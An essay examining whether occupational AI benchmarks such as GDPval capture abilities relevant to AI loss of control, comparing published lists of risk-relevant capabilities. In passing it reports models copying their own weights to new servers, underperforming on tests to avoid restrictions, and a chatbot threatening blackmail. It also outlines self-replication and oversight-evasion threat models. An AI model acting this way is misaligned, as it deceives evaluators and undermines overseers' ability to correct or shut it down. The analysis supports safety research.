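# Do labor-market benchmarks track the AI capabilities that matter for loss of control?

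## What is an occupational task suite, and what would losing control of AI mean?

An occupational task suite is a set of test tasks that researchers draw from many paid occupations to measure how much human work an AI system can do. One task might give the system a small firm's ledgers for the year and ask for a finished set of accounts. AI safety researchers use "loss of control" to mean the possibility that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and that people cannot readily regain it. The abilities they discuss in this context are different, and a standard example is an AI's ability to keep a copy of itself running after its operators have shut it down.

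How well scores on paid work indicate an AI's power, and so its danger, depends on how researchers choose and count the tasks, and on what losing control would take. An AI that can do most jobs sounds like one that could do most things. But accounting, for example, doesn't involve surviving a shutdown, and it is unclear whether success at preparing accounts says anything about success at that.

### How O*NET describes work

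Researchers who want their tasks to represent the labor market often start from O*NET, a public database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Its taxonomy has 1,016 occupational titles, 923 of which have data. O*NET's *Browse by Job Family* groups the occupations into 23 job families, such as community and social services, by the work people do and the skills, education, training and credentials they need.

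Each occupation has its own list of task statements, which are short descriptions of duties. The current release contains 18,838 statements, each belonging to exactly one occupation, according to O*NET's *Task Statements*. The entries for accountants and auditors in O*NET's *Occupation keyword search* include preparing or verifying annual reports and financial statements, and conferring with company officials about financial and regulatory matters. O*NET classes a task as "core" if it reaches at least 67% on relevance and averages at least 3.0 on importance, and as "supplemental" otherwise. "Importance" here means importance to the job, which may differ from importance for other purposes. Much of the underlying data comes from job incumbents and occupational experts, who supplied new data on 208 occupations for the August 2026 release, according to O*NET's *What's New?*.

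Each O*NET task statement belongs to a single occupation, so O*NET also classifies tasks by work activity to show what different jobs have in common. It links the statements to more than 2,000 detailed work activities (such as "Prepare financial documents" for accountants), which it groups into 325 intermediate activities and then into 41 general ones. The general activities apply across the economy and include "Selling or Influencing Others", "Resolving Conflicts and Negotiating with Others" and "Training and Teaching Others", as listed in O*NET's *Browse by Work Activities*. An AI test can therefore be classified in O*NET both by the job it comes from and by the kind of activity it calls for.

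The O*NET database bases its list of occupations on the Standard Occupational Classification, which all US federal agencies use for occupational statistics. The Bureau of Labor Statistics describes this classification as covering work that people perform "for pay or profit". The database therefore has no separate entry for an activity that no employer or customer pays for, however difficult or consequential it may be.

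AI researchers usually narrow the material further. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked workers which of their tasks they would like AI to take over. The researchers kept only tasks that workers can do on a computer and perform at least monthly, which left 2,131 tasks in 287 occupations. Both filters make sense for a survey about everyday work, but a test that used them would leave out physical work and rare tasks, such as responding to an emergency that comes once in several years.

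### What it means to weight a domain

Once a suite has tasks from many domains, its designers must decide how much each domain counts. The overall score is the sum of w × s across the domains, where s is the share of a domain's tasks that an AI completes to the required standard and w is the domain's weight. The weights add up to 1. Employment weighting sets w to the domain's share of all jobs, and wage weighting sets it to the domain's share of all pay.

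Weights of this kind can also show where existing tests don't match the economy. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, mapped 43 benchmarks for AI agents, including GDPval, onto O*NET and compared the spread of test tasks with the spread of employment and pay. For pay, they multiplied the number of workers in each occupation by the median salary and added up the results within each domain. For general work activities such as negotiating, which are not occupations themselves, they multiplied each occupation's employment by O*NET's rating of how important the activity is to that occupation. The product roughly indicates how much the labor market as a whole relies on an activity and, as they point out, is not a count of workers.

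The choice between jobs and pay matters. The table uses May 2025 figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). It uses mean rather than median pay so that multiplying jobs by pay gives an occupation's total wage bill.

| Occupation | Jobs | Mean annual pay | Share of all jobs | Share of all wages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast food and counter workers | 3.9 million | $32,150 | 2.5% | 1.2% |
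| Accountants and auditors | 1,449,500 | $94,750 | 0.93% | 1.27% |
| Information security analysts | 190,650 | $132,510 | 0.12% | 0.23% |
| All occupations | 155,495,730 | $69,770 | 100% | 100% |

Fast food workers outnumber accountants by more than two and a half to one, but accountants count for slightly more when occupations are weighted by wages instead of number of workers. Weighting by wages also almost doubles the share of information security analysts, who protect computer systems, but they remain a very small part of the total.

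Both schemes are valid ways to measure work in the economy, one by how many people do it and the other by how much employers spend on it. But both have the same gaps as the statistics they use. The Bureau's survey excludes the self-employed, household workers, most of agriculture and military-specific occupations. Anyone who takes weights straight from it gives soldiers' work a weight of zero, only because the Bureau does not collect those wages.

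Coverage, a separate measure, is the unweighted share of a taxonomy's categories that contain at least one test task. A category with one task counts as much as a category with a thousand, so a suite can have high coverage with very few tasks in most categories.

### Active and passive loss of control

The most widely circulated official definition of loss of control is probably the one in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit. In its scenarios, one or more general-purpose AI systems come to operate outside of anyone's control, and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. That is a demanding standard. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail and ruin them. Nobody had intended such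 output, but the developer could still change or withdraw the model, and the report distinguishes such misbehavior from loss of control.

They also distinguish active from passive loss of control. In the active form, an AI system undermines human oversight, for example by disabling the software that monitors it or hiding what it has done, and people cannot readily regain control. In the passive form, people hand so many decisions to AI that they can no longer steer outcomes, even though no AI resists them. For example, lenders, hospitals and ministries might each delegate a little more every year until no one on the staff understands the decisions well enough to overrule them.

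People delegate the work that AI does well, so competence across occupations is part of how passive loss of control would happen. The connection to active loss of control is much less obvious, and most of the dispute over labor-market tests is about that form.

Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some of those Bengio and colleagues cite consider outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible. Others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them.

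### Capability, propensity, and access and permissions

On their account, those three sources of disagreement are also the three conditions that would all have to hold at once for active loss of control to occur.

A capability is something a system can do. Bengio and colleagues list seven relevant capabilities, from deception to autonomous replication. They define all seven by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming anything about consciousness.

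Propensity is what a system tends to do. A model might be able to deceive its users but rarely do so. A harmful propensity could arise because a person instructs the system to undermine control. The more common worry is misalignment, a tendency to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of the system's developers, its users or society.

Access and permissions are features of the setting in which people deploy an AI system. Access covers the resources and channels through which the system can affect the world, such as an internet connection or cloud computers. Permissions are the actions it is authorized to take, such as running code or moving money. Bengio and colleagues add a third feature, criticality, which is the importance of the systems that the AI interacts with. A bookkeeping assistant that can make payments and create new servers poses different risks from one that can only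 read ledgers, even if both use the same model with the same abilities and tendencies.

Bengio and colleagues report a laboratory result that shows why it helps to distinguish propensity from capability. Experimenters presented a model with code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as its own, and when they gave it the opportunity, it copied them to new servers. This is evidence about propensity, at least under those conditions. It is weaker evidence about capability, because copying files to a reachable server is easy and the experimenters had already supplied the access.

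Whether labor-market benchmarks track the abilities that matter for loss of control is mainly a question about capability. A good score on a bookkeeping task is little evidence of whether a model tends to conceal its actions, and no evidence of which systems a bank will connect it to. In practice, though, capability scores can also depend on a model's tendencies. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual on capability tests after learning that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. A low score can therefore reflect a tendency to underperform as well as a lack of ability. This problem is likely to be worse for tests of dangerous abilities than for tests of bookkeeping, where a model has less reason to expect that a good result will lead to restrictions.

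### How a measure can be accurate and still mislead

A task suite becomes a proxy when people use it to judge something it does not directly test. In a driving test, for example, a careful examiner can accurately grade how a learner parks, merges and obeys signals in dry weather. If an insurer wants to know how the same learner would handle a skid on ice, more careful grading will not help, because the test did not include a skid.

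The test result may still be of some use to the insurer. If people who park and merge well also tend to handle skids well, perhaps because both require attention and a feel for the car, then the test predicts skid handling without measuring it. Similarly, scores on an AI task suite could track an ability that the suite leaves out. The scores would not be direct evidence of that ability, so the case for relying on them would depend on whether it improves along with the abilities the suite does test.

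An occupational task suite could fail as a proxy for the capabilities that matter for loss of control if it leaves them out, gives them negligible weight, or tests them only in a form that omits the hard part.

The simplest way a task suite can fail to measure a capability is to include no task that tests it. This could happen with a suite based on O*NET, which covers paid occupations. If no one earns a living by staying in operation against an employer's wishes, a designer who works faithfully from O*NET will never write a task about it. Reweighting the suite can't fix this, because it has no relevant task to weight.

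A benchmark can include tasks from a domain that matters for loss of control and still give them negligible weight. Bengio and colleagues count cybersecurity among the domains where progress bears on an AI's ability to persist despite attempts to shut it down. In an index that weights the whole labor market by employment, an AI that went from failing every information security task to passing every one would raise its overall score by about 0.12 points out of 100, or about 0.23 points with wage weights, although anyone who looked at that domain alone would notice the change. A suite that contained only computer-based occupations would give information security more weight.

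It is harder to notice when a suite includes a category but leaves out its hard tasks. O*NET defines "Selling or Influencing Others" as convincing people to buy goods or to otherwise change their minds or actions, which is close to how Bengio and colleagues define persuasion. But a test designer can fill that category with a request for a sales email. An AI that needed a suspicious engineer to give it a password would face a harder problem, because the engineer may check its story with a colleague.

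Self-replication is a similar case. A systems administration task might ask an AI to set up a service on a new cloud server, using an account that the test designer has already opened. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that the models of the time could not reliably complete some key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks required to open a cloud computing account. A test that supplies the account omits that step. Giving the task more weight would not help, because its score would still come from the easier part of the problem.

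## How do labor-market benchmarks choose their tasks, and what do they cover?

A task suite's gaps depend on how its designers choose tasks. Designers who want to represent the labor market usually find out which work employers pay most for and write tests of that work.

### Where economic weighting came from

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. This definition has a practical advantage over those based on intelligence, because governments already collect figures on what employers pay for work. But it only sets a threshold, so it gives no way to compare an AI that can do a tenth of that work with one that can do a third.

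Tom Davidson turned a similar idea into a scale in a report on the speed of AI progress for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. He measured AI by the share of all cognitive tasks it could readily perform, weighting each task by its economic value in 2020. "Readily" means that organizations would profit from adapting their work to the AI and could do so within a year. Cognitive tasks include the thinking parts of physical jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak, but not the physical labor.

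Davidson wanted to estimate how long it would take to go from AI that could automate 20% of this work to AI that could automate all of it. He thought 5% was too low a starting point because a few isolated successes, such as automated driving, could account for that much. At 20%, AI could add roughly $10 trillion a year to the world economy, since world output is about $100 trillion a year and about half of that goes to labor.

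He acknowledges that his framework can't predict when AI will become superhuman at persuasion or deception, although he thinks it plausible that these milestones correlate with the ones it can predict. He also believes that AI able to replace all human cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently. On that view, a score of 100% on his scale would be alarming, but it is much less clear how much danger a score of 40% would indicate.

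### How GDPval chooses occupations

The best-known test based on economic value is GDPval, which OpenAI released in 2025. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues describe choosing industries first and then occupations within them.

GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that each contributed more than 5% of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024, from real estate at 13.8% to information at 5.4%. It assigns each occupation to the sector that employs most of its members, which puts a few in unexpected places, such as private detectives under retail trade. Within each sector, it includes the five "predominantly digital" occupations with the highest total pay, except in retail trade, which supplied only four. Together, the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, somewhat more than a quarter of all US wages.

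To decide whether an occupation is digital, the researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, label each of its O*NET tasks as digital or manual. They then took O*NET's ratings of each task's frequency, importance and relevance, divided each rating by its maximum, and averaged the three to get the task's weight. An occupation counts as digital if its digital tasks make up at least 60% of the total weight of all its tasks.

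Counter and rental clerks, who rent out items such as tools or cars, barely passed. GPT-4o labeled ten of their 16 tasks digital, and those ten add up to 63.86%. Some of the labels are debatable. GPT-4o classed advising customers on the use and care of merchandise as digital, but greeting customers and discussing what they want to rent as manual. If it had classed the advice as manual too, the total would have fallen to 57.34% and GDPval would have excluded rental clerks. Most of the 44 occupations aren't this close to the cutoff. Accountants, lawyers and software developers, for example, all score 100%.

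Ranking by total pay also excludes small occupations, even well-paid ones. Information security analysts are not among GDPval's 44 occupations. They earn about $25 billion a year combined, while the lowest-ranked occupation chosen from professional, scientific and technical services, the sector that fits them best, earns $108.77 billion. The same $25 billion would have ranked first in the information sector, where producers and directors lead with $16.6 billion. GDPval has no occupation devoted mainly to computer security because of this selection rule, regardless of whether security work is important or hard to test.

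### How experts write and grade the tasks

Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals with at least four years' experience in their occupation, and 14 on average. These professionals based the tasks on work they had done and matched the tasks to O*NET task statements. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, spreadsheet or slide deck. At least three people reviewed each task. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. The median task takes a professional about four hours, and the longest takes 605 hours.

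The published results come from a smaller "gold" set of 220 tasks, five per occupation. An expert in the occupation sees the request and reference files, then ranks unlabeled deliverables from models and a human professional. Each comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model attempts every task three times, and three experts grade each attempt. The main score is the share of comparisons in which the expert rates the model's work at least as good as the human's.

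The blinding is imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Agreement between experts also averages only 71%, on a measure that gives half credit when only one of them calls a tie. Small differences between models therefore deserve some caution.

The tasks leave out much ordinary office work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded work that requires communication between people, proprietary software, personally identifiable information or extensive tacit knowledge. The requests also supply the full context, whereas an employee often has to work out what the problem is. When the researchers cut the requests to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to figure out the missing context.

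GDPval also excludes "dangerous or clearly harmful task types". The rule is sensible for a public test of professional work, but designers who follow it are unlikely to write a task about tricking a colleague out of a password or hiding a process from a system administrator. GDPval would therefore reveal such abilities only indirectly.

### Working out an economic weight

The economic weight of a domain is the total pay of everyone who works in it:

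weight of domain *d* = sum, over every occupation *o* in *d*, of employment(*o*) × salary(*o*)

A domain's share is its weight divided by the total for all domains. For example, a small domain might contain only two occupations, accountants and information security analysts. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for May 2025, the 1,449,500 accountants and auditors earn $94,750 on average, for a total of $137.3 billion. The 190,650 information security analysts earn $132,510 on average, for a total of $25.3 billion. The domain's weight is therefore $162.6 billion, or 1.5% of a national wage bill of about $10.85 trillion. Accountants contribute more than five-sixths of that weight, so a score for this domain would mostly reflect accounting.

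GDPval uses total pay to choose its occupations but not to weight its results. Each occupation has the same number of tasks, so each counts for 1/44 of the result. The table compares that with the share each occupation would have if tasks were weighted by pay, using the May 2024 pay figures that Patwardhan and colleagues report.

| Occupation | Total annual pay | Share of pay across the 44 occupations | Share of GDPval tasks |
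|---|---|---|---|
| General and operations managers | $477.16 billion | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Registered nurses | $323.05 billion | 10.8% | 2.3% |
| Software developers | $239.18 billion | 8.0% | 2.3% |
| Film and video editors | $2.41 billion | 0.08% | 2.3% |
| Concierges | $1.80 billion | 0.06% | 2.3% |

GDPval's score counts concierges as much as operations managers, who collectively earn 265 times as much. A score of 50% therefore doesn't mean that a model can do half of the work by value, even within the 44 occupations. Equal counting may still be reasonable because it prevents a few large occupations from dominating the result, and OpenAI also reports results by occupation. But "economically weighted" describes how OpenAI chose what to test better than it describes the score.

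### Sampling projects instead of occupations

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues released in October 2025, contains 240 projects. Most are jobs that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and game development. An AI agent receives the brief and input files, and graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

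This approach relies less on a designer's idea of what a job involves, because a client wanted the work done. However, it represents the freelance market, not the whole labor market. Clients hire freelancers for self-contained jobs that they can hand over and pay for separately, not for long-term responsibilities such as supervising a hospital ward for ten years.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both sample paid work in reasonable ways, but their early results, in the autumn of 2025, gave almost opposite impressions of how much of it AI could do. On GDPval's gold set, experts rated the work of the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. OpenAI's own models ranged from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. On the Remote Labor Index, the best agent, Manus, produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Differences between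 the agents can't explain most of the gap. The freelance projects were typically longer and more visual, and success required a complete product that a client would accept.

Those figures are out of date. *JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reported that by May 2026, GDPval scores were above 70 and approaching saturation, the point at which a test no longer separates the best models. OpenAI has since moved to an internal second version that uses long, complex workflows from real projects in fields such as consulting, finance and design, which is closer to the Remote Labor Index's approach. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest of the models tested on this version, 6.2 percentage points ahead of GPT-6 Astra. Scores on the two versions are not comparable because their tasks differ. The Remote Labor Index figure of 2.5%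 is more than a year old, so it is not a reliable measure of current agents.

Li and colleagues object to choosing tasks by economic value because they think it treats AI as a replacement for workers. Their benchmark, JobBench, uses a survey by Shao and colleagues of which tasks workers would like to hand over to AI. For reporters, GDPval includes a task of editing an article from a prepared packet of sources. Reporters most wanted help with checking facts, so JobBench includes a task of comparing several years of water-quality data with official guidance to find places where contamination exceeded the limits. The best system, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.9% on JobBench's main set in May 2026.

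Economic value still affects which occupations JobBench covers. Li and colleagues first kept the occupations whose workers were on average keen to delegate, then ranked those by total wages. A worker's wish to delegate a task is no better than the worker's salary at indicating how dangerous the task is.

### What 43 benchmarks cover between them

Choosing a benchmark's occupations carefully does not guarantee that AI developers will test those occupations, because developers also use many benchmarks built for other purposes. In March 2026, Wang and colleagues mapped 43 of these other benchmarks onto O*NET. In each one, an AI agent acts in an interactive setting, such as a web browser, and at least some tasks resemble real work. Together they contain 72,342 tasks.

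They labeled only a sample of the tasks because many benchmarks contain thousands of near-identical ones. They sampled each large benchmark in small batches until further batches added little coverage, which left 10,288 tasks. GPT-5 read each task's instructions and listed every work domain and skill (their term for O*NET's work activities) that the task involved. One task can fall under several categories, and coverage is the share of the taxonomy's categories that have at least one task.

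According to the study's main text, two annotators checked the labels of 90 examples by hand, with agreement of 90.9% for domains and 89.3% for skills. According to an appendix, three annotators checked 20 examples from each benchmark, with agreement of 92% for domains and 93% for skills. The two accounts don't match, but both suggest that around nine in ten labels are reasonable. Some disagreements have no right answer. For example, a task to build a music recommendation system could belong to media or to computing.

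The 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of domains (O*NET's 23 job families) and 85.4% of skills (its 41 general work activities). GDPval alone covers 11 of the domains (47.8%) and 24 of the skills (58.5%), and no other single benchmark covers more of either. GDPval's figures are based on its 220 gold tasks, so the full set of 1,320 might cover more. The Remote Labor Index covers only 21.7% of domains and 17.1% of skills, but Wang and colleagues had just nine of its projects, so this is weak evidence about the whole benchmark.

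Coverage also depends heavily on how broad the categories are. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the same 220 gold-set tasks involve 26 of the 41 general activities (63.4%) but cover only 208 of 1,470 individual O*NET tasks (about 14%). A broad category such as "Getting Information" is easy to cover because a single task that involves looking something up is enough.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) used 16 tasks to represent 287 occupations that involve computers in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, an earlier study by some of the same researchers. They identified five broad skills, such as data analysis and writing, that together affect 71.9% of those occupations' tasks, and wrote or borrowed a few tasks for each skill. This is a practical way to compare how people and AI agents work, which was the study's aim. But it would be a poor basis for claiming that an agent can do 71.9% of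 the work, because an agent that can predict stock prices may still fail at many other kinds of data analysis.

### Where the tests are concentrated

Coverage doesn't measure how many tasks each category has, so Wang and colleagues also counted the tasks. They found that the tasks were overwhelmingly in computing and mathematics, a domain that accounts for only 7.6% of US employment, and that most of these involved programming.

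Benchmarks neglect even some domains where most of the work is digital. Wang and colleagues had another model classify each occupation's tasks as digital or physical, and it rated management work as 88% digital. Yet only 1.4% of the benchmark examples concern management. Legal work is 70% digital but makes up 0.3% of examples, and architecture and engineering work is 71% digital but makes up 0.7%. The evidence on physical work is thinner because the study included only two benchmarks that represent it, and Wang and colleagues advise caution about those results.

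Benchmarks cover skills just as unevenly. They concentrate on "Getting Information" and "Working with Computers", which account for 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when jobs are weighted by how important each activity is to them. They barely cover "Interacting with Others", a group of activities that includes negotiating, supervising and persuading, even though it is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern mostly to convenience. Programming tasks are easy to put into words and easy to grade automatically, whereas a manager's decision is hard to score when its effects appear a year later. I think this explains most of the imbalance, but there is also a good reason to test programming heavily. As they acknowledge, software can do work in many other domains, so progress in programming may matter more than its share of employment suggests.

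A task can belong to a domain and still be much simpler than the real work. Of the tasks in the study, 27.0% involve only one skill, while 32.6% involve four or more. Wang and colleagues also divided records of agents' work into steps and measured a task's complexity by the number of steps. They defined an agent's autonomy as the highest complexity at which it succeeds at a chosen rate, such as 80%. Outside computing, business and office work, most of the tasks had no more than six steps. Even in software engineering, success fell sharply as the number of steps grew. The agents in these records are older than today's, so the success rates are out of date, but the shortage of complex tasks is a property of the benchmarks. They may cover mainly the simplest parts of a manager's job.

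### Matching the economy or matching risk

Wang and colleagues recommend that new benchmarks either target domains that are highly digital but rarely tested, such as management and legal work, or cover a wide range of domains. They also want a better balance of skills, more realistic tasks, and results that show how performance changes with complexity. These recommendations serve their aim well, which is for benchmarks to reflect the work people do and its value.

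Someone who wanted a benchmark to reflect risk would consider how much competence in each domain raises the chance of a specified harm, rather than the domain's employment or pay. *Bench-2-CoP* is closer to this approach and compares benchmarks with the capabilities that European AI rules associate with serious risks.

Making a benchmark more representative of the labor market sometimes also makes it more informative about loss of control. More tasks that involve interacting with others would better reflect the economy, and might also reveal more about an AI's ability to influence people if the tasks include someone who is hard to convince. But the two aims can also conflict. Cutting computing to 7.6% of a suite, to match its share of employment, would make the suite more representative but could make it less informative about loss of control, because computing includes cybersecurity, which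 matters for whether an AI could resist being shut down.

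## Which capabilities do accounts of loss of control name?

Designing a test around risk requires a list of risk-relevant capabilities, the abilities that would help an AI escape human control. Researchers derive these lists from threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a harm would come about. For each step, they ask what an AI would have to do and which abilities it would need. The lists differ partly because the threat models differ.

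### From a threat model to a list

In one widely discussed threat model, an AI gets out of its developer's computers and keeps itself running elsewhere. The online essay *Autonomous replication and adaptation* breaks this into making money (for example through cybercrime or freelance work), using it to get more computing power, installing and maintaining more copies of the AI, and overcoming obstacles along the way.

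Each part has its own requirements. An AI that freelances has to find clients, do the work and receive payment without a legal identity. To rent a server, it has to open an account and get past any identity check. To keep its copies running, it has to pay the bills, repair faults and avoid anyone trying to shut it down. Researchers can break each of these requirements down further until they reach something specific enough to test.

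For RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues divided self-replication into four parts: obtaining resources, copying the model's weights out of secure storage, installing the model on new computers, and persisting there for long periods. According to AISI, they then broke these down further into 20 evaluations containing 86 tasks.

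The list of capabilities depends on what the threat model assumes. For example, copying the model's weights out is hard if the developer guards them, but an AI can skip this step if the developer has already published them.

In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) compare two threat models. In the first, an AI agent escapes and acquires resources by itself, which would take abilities that they think current systems have not fully demonstrated. In the second, an institution deploys an agent in its own infrastructure, and the agent pursues its task beyond the limits that people intended. They conclude that the second requires only existing capabilities. A list of capabilities based on the second model need not include replication, because the institution is already running the agent.

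Even with a fixed threat model, it can be hard to say which capabilities a step requires. METR (2024), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists this uncertainty as one difficulty in designing tests of dangerous abilities. Nobody has watched an AI take over a data center, so researchers have to reason from how people commit similar acts, and an AI might do them differently.

### Abilities for gaining power

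One of the best-known early lists comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) names six "superpowers" that would be particularly important to an AI that wanted to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, explains how the AI could use each one. Intelligence amplification would let it improve its own mind, and strategizing would let it reach distant goals against opposition. It could use social manipulation to win support and escape human control, and hacking to steal hardware and money. Technology research would give it weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would earn it money to spend on the takeover.

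Economic productivity is the only one of Bostrom's six superpowers that labor-market benchmarks are designed to measure, and he treats it as a source of funds. His standard is also far higher than that of any occupational test. An ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilization, so an AI could match the world's best accountant and still fall far short.

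Bostrom's list follows from his threat model. In his scenario, an AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement, then makes long-term plans in secret while pretending to be friendly, and finally acts in the open. He also thinks an AI might not need to start with every superpower, because one narrow skill could produce others. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might use that skill to give itself social skills. The computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that Bostrom assumes a large gain in intelligence would bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Davis suggests that a supercomputer might be to a person what an elephant is to a mouse, since an elephant has a much larger brain than a mouse but no control over mice.

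In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) sets a lower standard. He says an AI has "advanced capabilities" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that grant significant power in today's world when performed at an advanced level. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. An AI could meet this definition while being poor at most jobs, because it only has to excel at some set of these tasks.

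Carlsmith adds two properties that an AI would need for its abilities to pose the kind of threat he has in mind. It must make and carry out plans based on a model of the world, and that model must be good enough to predict what gaining power would achieve. As a rough test of the second property, he asks whether the system could work out what would happen if it had more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but fails this test because it has no model of anything beyond the board.

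He also describes eleven factors that would affect whether an AI's attempt to gain power succeeded, including secrecy, money, computing power, human labor and coordination between copies. Several of these depend partly on conditions outside the AI. Factories would be easier for an AI to control if they were already automated, and its skill at hacking matters only relative to the defenses of the time, which other AI systems may have strengthened.

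### Abilities that developers can test

Bostrom and Carlsmith asked whether AI could disempower humanity. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) lists nine dangerous capabilities for AI developers to test for: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness and self-proliferation. Situational awareness includes a model's ability to identify itself as a model and to detect whether it is being trained, evaluated or deployed.

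The list covers misuse by people as well as misaligned AI, so it includes help with building a biological weapon. Some entries also combine several abilities. Self-proliferation, for example, includes breaking out of a restricted environment, exploiting weaknesses in monitoring, earning money and buying cloud computing. A single score for self-proliferation could therefore fail to distinguish a model that can earn money but not break out from one that can break out but not earn money.

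*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, still divides the abilities in much the same way. Its risk category "AI possessing dangerous capabilities" lists eight of the nine, all but long-horizon planning.

Bengio and colleagues concentrate on loss of control, and their seven capabilities are more closely tied to it:

- agentic capabilities, which include planning, using tools and pursuing goals despite obstacles
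- deception
- theory of mind, the ability to infer and predict what people believe and want
- situational awareness
- oversight evasion
- persuasion
- autonomous replication and adaptation

Bengio and colleagues call their selection of capabilities non-exhaustive. It omits hacking and AI research, but they discuss both elsewhere. Automated AI research, for example, could bring loss of control closer by speeding up AI progress.

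The longest list comes from the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts developed the code, and it came out on July 10, 2025, according to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* lists 14 capabilities as possible sources of serious risk. They include offensive cyber capabilities, evading human oversight, and general abilities such as using tools, learning new tasks and processing both images and text.

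The 14 capabilities should not all be treated as loss-of-control capabilities, because the code specifies four risks. Besides loss of control, these are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. The code's separate description of loss of control mentions a shorter set of abilities: self-reasoning, self-replication, self-improvement, deception, and creating or improving AI systems autonomously.

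### What the lists have in common

The table compares the five lists. "Partly" means the ability appears inside a broader entry or in the surrounding discussion but has no entry of its own.

| Ability | Bostrom | Carlsmith | Shevlane and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and planning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
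| Hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AI development | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Situational awareness | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deception | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evading oversight | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Replication | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons or other powerful technology | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Earning money | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | No |

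Only planning and persuasion have their own entries on all five lists. Hacking and AI development come close. AI development is also one of just five capabilities on a 2025 list that *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, uses as background. The other four are agency, deception, situational awareness, and autonomous replication and adaptation.

Some abilities appear on only one or two lists. Only Bengio and colleagues give theory of mind its own entry, although Shevlane and colleagues describe predicting how a lie will affect someone as part of deception. Only the EU code has a separate entry for controlling physical systems. Political strategy appears in Carlsmith's definition and on Shevlane and colleagues' list, but the two more recent lists have no entry for it.

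The older lists give more weight to money and technology, and the newer ones to situational awareness and evading oversight, probably because the lists have different purposes. An AI trying to overpower civilization needs enormous resources. But an AI could escape control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, without ruling anyone, and the ability to avoid detection may matter more for that than wealth.

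The overlap between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because their writers did not work independently. Carlsmith drew on Bostrom's superpowers when he described how an AI might gain power. Yoshua Bengio co-wrote Shevlane and colleagues' paper and chaired the *International AI Safety Report*. So the five lists that name persuasion are not five independent findings that it matters. The reason to include persuasion is that in some threat models an AI needs a person's help.

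### Abilities and tendencies

Several behaviors often listed as dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown, are propensities. Shevlane and colleagues put resistance to shutdown and the pursuit of power under a different kind of test from capabilities. The EU code also lists ten propensities separately, including misalignment with human intent, collusion with other AI systems, and harmful resistance to changes in the model's goals.

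Accounts of loss of control often don't separate capabilities from propensities. The EU code's own description includes both power-seeking, a propensity, and self-replication, a capability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) lists self-preservation, another propensity, among eight properties that it describes as mostly capabilities.

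Whether a model counts as capable of deception depends on the definition. Shevlane and colleagues define deception as having the skills to deceive people, such as keeping track of what to withhold. Bengio and colleagues define it as behavior that systematically produces false beliefs. A model that could lie expertly but never did would have the capability under the first definition and, read literally, would lack it under the second. Test designers also have to choose between testing ability and testing behavior. They can instruct a model to mislead someone to learn whether it can, or give it an ordinary task and see whether it misleads someone anyway, which would also show something about its tendencies.

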